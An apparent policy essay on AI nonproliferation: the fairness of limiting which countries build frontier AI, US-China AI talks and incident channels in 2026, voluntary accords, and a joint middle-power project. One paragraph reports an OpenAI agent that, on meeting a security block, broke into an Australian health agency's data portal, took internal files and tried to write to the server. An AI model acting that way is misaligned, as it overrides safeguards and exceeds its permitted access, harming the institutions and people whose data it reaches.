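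Middle powers such as France, Canada and South Korea can't match the United States or China on their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes them as choosing between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, raise its prices or cut them off. If they avoid foreign AI, they may fall behind economically and militarily. An agreement that guaranteed them access would improve their position, while one that only banned them from building frontier models would make the dependency permanent.

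Poorer countries would give up the option of developing the restricted AI themselves, which few of them could do soon. If companies stopped publishing capable open-weight models, these countries would also lose a source of AI they have now, and a supplier could withdraw any hosted access that replaced it.

The companies have mixed interests. Common limits would protect a cautious developer from less cautious rivals, and might save it money. Mahmood reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were among those who called for slower frontier development in September, and that Anthropic's leaked filing for a stock market listing showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the filing also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors would probably pay much less for a company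 that couldn't build better models. Established developers would gain if the rules kept out new competitors, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when those developers ask for rules.

### The case that the bargain is unfair

An AI nonproliferation agreement would allow only some countries to hold dangerous AI. These would be whichever countries happened to be ahead when the negotiators met. The NPT made the same kind of division, and the five countries it recognised as nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons.

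Dividing countries into those that have the technology and those that don't could do more damage with AI than with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons add nothing to a country's income, so Brazil and Japan could grow richer without them. Advanced AI could raise productivity in nearly every industry and speed up research, including research on AI itself. A country without it might fall further behind every year, leaving it with less power each time it tried to renegotiate the agreement.

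The leading countries would also have a conflict of interest. They would decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which governments are responsible enough to have them, and whether they had delivered the benefits they owed. Their companies would sell the excluded countries access to systems that those countries had promised not to build. Most of the people affected can't vote in American elections, and nobody can vote out the Chinese government. Their own governments might consent only because refusing would mean losing access to chips, which would make that consent less meaningful.

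The leaders in AI also haven't shown that their own AI is safe for others. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data in Australia ran into a security block. *World Weekly: A "Turning Point" for Chinese and American AI?* (2026), from Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, reports that the agent broke into the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly in September. A rule that stopped Australia from building frontier AI but let OpenAI continue would not have prevented this.

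Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that the unrestricted spread of dangerous AI may harm weaker countries most. A poor country gains little from a right to build frontier AI if it can't afford to do so, but it can still be harmed by anyone who can. It also has fewer defences. In 2022 a criminal gang's attacks on government computers led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, about a year after the first vaccines became available. If someone used AI to create a new disease, people in those countries would probably again wait longest for protection.

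That reply justifies keeping dangerous AI from spreading, but it doesn't justify an exception for the leaders. A government could accept it and still conclude that nobody should build such systems. The exception may exist because nobody can force the leaders to give up what they have, but that doesn't justify it. A better defence is that somebody needs advanced AI to find weaknesses in software, or to design vaccines, before attackers strike. If so, the leaders should have to share the software fixes and vaccines with the countries they ask to hold back.

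### Terms that might answer the objection

The most direct answer is to bind the leaders too. An agreement could set a date by which they must stop training models above a threshold, and release the other members from their commitments if they don't. Article VI of the NPT has no such deadline. MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to this approach because its training limits apply to everyone. But it gives the United States and China the only seats on its first Executive Council, so it does less to address unequal power than unequal limits.

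Members could also earn permissions by meeting a security standard, whatever their position when the agreement began. This would be fairer than a fixed list of countries, but each country that qualified would be another place from which a dangerous model could leak. A leading country that took nonproliferation seriously would want very few others to qualify, so the same limits for every member would serve the agreement's purpose better than permissions that any member could earn.

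The countries leading in AI could give other governments a majority on the panel that decides whether the leaders have delivered the benefits they promised. The leaders would be more likely to accept this than to let outsiders vote on how they use military AI. The agreement could also require members to renew it every ten years, which would give the other governments the kind of leverage that countries without nuclear weapons lost when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely in 1995. However, a cautious government might stockpile chips in case the renewal failed.

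An agreement could also make countries liable for accidents, as space law does. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar rule for AI would give Australia a claim against the United States over an incident like OpenAI's. Compensation would be useless after a large enough catastrophe, but it would make governments pay for smaller failures whose costs now fall on people abroad.

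### Whether rivals need to be equal

Even if smaller countries were offered fair terms, the United States and China would still have to agree to limit themselves. Mahmood argues that history makes this unlikely. In this account, rivals have signed bilateral agreements on strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal overall, or when the weaker side chose to lock in a disadvantage because it couldn't win the competition. Several US agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia, including SALT II, START and New START, set identical caps for both countries. By Mahmood's figures, China is not at parity, since its domestic production of AI computing power is about 4% of the American level and its laboratories are six to twelve months behind.

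The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supports part of the argument. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, largely because it couldn't outbuild the Americans. American codebreakers had read the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates and knew how much they would concede. But the United States also gave up building a fleet that could have overtaken Britain's and settled for equality. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, so an unequal agreement was possible but didn't last.

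The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space is harder to reconcile with Mahmood's view. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed it. Both could go on testing underground, so the treaty didn't end the United States' lead, but it restricted how both countries developed a strategic technology. Unequal rivals may therefore be able to ban a practice that endangers them both without settling who is ahead. An AI equivalent might be a joint ban on publishing the weights of models that can help someone make a biological weapon.

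Mahmood's exception for a weaker side that has given up also makes the rule hard to disprove, because it can explain almost any unequal treaty after the fact. There have been few such treaties, and many involved the same two countries. The rule also covers only agreements between two rivals, and nearly every country joined the NPT even though it is openly unequal. So the argument weighs much more against a US-China limit on frontier AI than against a deal in which the two countries jointly restrict everyone else, though that deal is also the easiest to criticize as unfair.

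It isn't clear what parity in AI would mean. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Nuclear rivals were equal enough to negotiate once each could retaliate, but nobody knows whether a country with slightly weaker AI could protect itself in a similar way. If it could, the United States and China may already be close enough to negotiate, but if a small lead can become decisive, they may never feel equal enough to be safe.

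### Widening the lead before negotiating

According to Mahmood, some US policymakers conclude from the history that the United States should extend its lead to as much as two years before negotiating. Closing the gaps in export controls would slow China, and China might then prefer a deal soon to a worse deal later.

Pressure of this kind has worked at least once. In 1979 NATO decided to put new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983, but they returned in 1985, and in 1987 the two sides agreed to eliminate the whole class. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But reaching the agreement took eight years and probably depended on a change of Soviet leader.

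Eight years would be a very long time in AI, and even the two-year lead could take a while to build. If the United States is nine months ahead, the middle of Mahmood's range, it would need to gain another 15 months. If Chinese developers progressed at half the American speed, the gap would grow by half a month every month and take 30 months to reach two years. Even if China made no progress, it would take 15 months. There is little sign so far of the lag growing like this. The main US chip controls date from October 2022, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag since 2023 is only seven months.

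American companies would also have to keep advancing during those months, because the lead can't grow otherwise. That makes sense if the main danger is China's AI. But if the danger is that developers lose control of the most capable systems, the plan brings that danger closer before negotiations start. The United States might also lose interest in a deal once it was two years ahead, as the leader does in Stafford and Trager's model when the laggard is too far behind to threaten it.

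China may also see the plan as proof that the United States wants to contain it. Amodei faced this problem in September 2026, when he published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips.

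China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. These are political statements about an essay that bound no one, and China might have criticised any proposal that kept the chip controls. Still, the complaint has some merit. The controls appear to Washington to make slowing down safe, because American companies could ease off without China overtaking them, but to Beijing they suggest that the United States wants China weakened before talks begin.

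A government that expects a rival to contain it has good reason to build its own chips, steal what it can and avoid depending on that rival. China has already limited its purchases of American chips while it develops its own. But chip controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. The US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on 16 November, and three days later Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen and asked for closer coordination on AI risks.

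The evidence is too thin to show which effect is stronger. The United States could reduce the conflict between pressure and negotiation by stating in advance which chips China could get in return for specific restraint and inspections. A two-year head start without such an offer gives China strong reason to think that the aim is to keep it weak. It would have less reason to think so if it could end the restrictions by accepting the same limits as the United States.

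### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have built up their talks on AI slowly. Officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that a first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations.

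Trump and Xi then met at the White House on 24 September. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two days of meetings ended without a formal AI agreement. The dialogue and channel do not require either government to slow AI development or share technology, and they include no means of verification.

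Lonergan describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Such a channel could one day help a nonproliferation agreement, because if thieves took the weights of a dangerous model, a quick warning would let the other government watch for copies. But nobody has said publicly whether theft would count as an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, an American research organisation, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating.

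Trump has welcomed the channel but resisted anything more demanding. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal on 2 October, barely a week after the summit. These positions are consistent, since a warning line requires almost nothing of the United States, while joint safety rules might restrict its companies.

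The White House promised the two governments' next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. But neither AsiaOne's report nor Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. It is therefore unclear whether officials held the promised exchange or counted the presidents' conversation as enough.

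Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed not to let AI carry out major military actions without a human involved. Xinhua quoted Xi's call to keep AI under human control but didn't mention a military agreement. If both governments accept Bessent's version, the agreement limits how they use AI but not what they build, and there is no reported way to check compliance. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

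### The White House accord, the Paris Call and the UN appeal

The Trump administration has relied on companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The companies agreed to what the accord calls four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Mahmood points out that nothing in the accord legally compels them to act.

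People who were there drew opposite conclusions about the accord. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The audits could produce habits and information that a treaty would need. But the accord gives foreign governments no right to see the results and doesn't cover Chinese companies.

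The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more international, but the most important governments, the United States and China, didn't sign it, and neither did Google or Meta. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

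On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This would suit China's stated preference for the UN, and it could give poorer countries more say than a club would. But Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier, and the Secretary-General can't make any government negotiate.

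| Step in 2026 | Duty of restraint | Verification | Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | None | None | Views and warnings only |
| White House accord | Voluntary safety controls, with no limit on speed | Audits and outside evaluators, with no legal force | None reported |
| Paris Call | No common risk limits | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Alerts about serious incidents |
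| Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it | Only on military use | None reported | None reported |
| Guterres's appeal | None until governments agree on a framework | Independent oversight proposed | None reported |

The table omits Amodei's essay and Trump's statements because they are positions, not commitments. None of the steps in the table involves restraint in exchange for a share of AI's benefits.

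### A joint frontier project for middle powers

Countries that don't want to wait for American or Chinese terms could try to build frontier AI together. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership of "bridge powers". Members would pool chips, researchers and data, and share control of the resulting models. The group cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

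Pooling makes economic sense because a model costs about the same to train whether ten million people use it or a billion. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, including five sites with over 100,000 advanced chips each, which it planned to open by 2027. That sum would buy about one leading cluster. American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

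The group's best argument on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of them now have well-paid jobs in California and may not want to leave. The partnership could probably build a good model near the frontier, but staying there would be much harder unless the leaders agreed to slow down.

A credible project would give middle powers bargaining power, because the leaders would have more reason to guarantee access and give other countries a vote if the alternative was another frontier developer. A nonproliferation agreement would also make the project more attractive, because it would probably stop the release of open-weight models that middle powers could otherwise use. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already have leverage through the chip supply chain, and could make their cooperation on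 export controls conditional on better terms for everyone else.

But the project could also spread the capabilities an agreement is supposed to contain. Several governments would want access to the weights, and engineers would take the methods home. Uranium enrichment is a close parallel. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco, partly to avoid depending on American fuel. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco did give its owners an independent fuel supply, and it still operates.

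A safer version of the AI project would build the computing capacity and recruit the staff, but train only models below an agreed threshold while the leaders kept their promises. Members' hospitals, laboratories and companies would use the chips in the meantime, so the investment wouldn't be wasted if the group never trained a frontier model. The leaders would have to tolerate a group of countries that could start training models above the threshold on short notice, and the group would need to guard its research as strictly as it expects the leaders to guard theirs.
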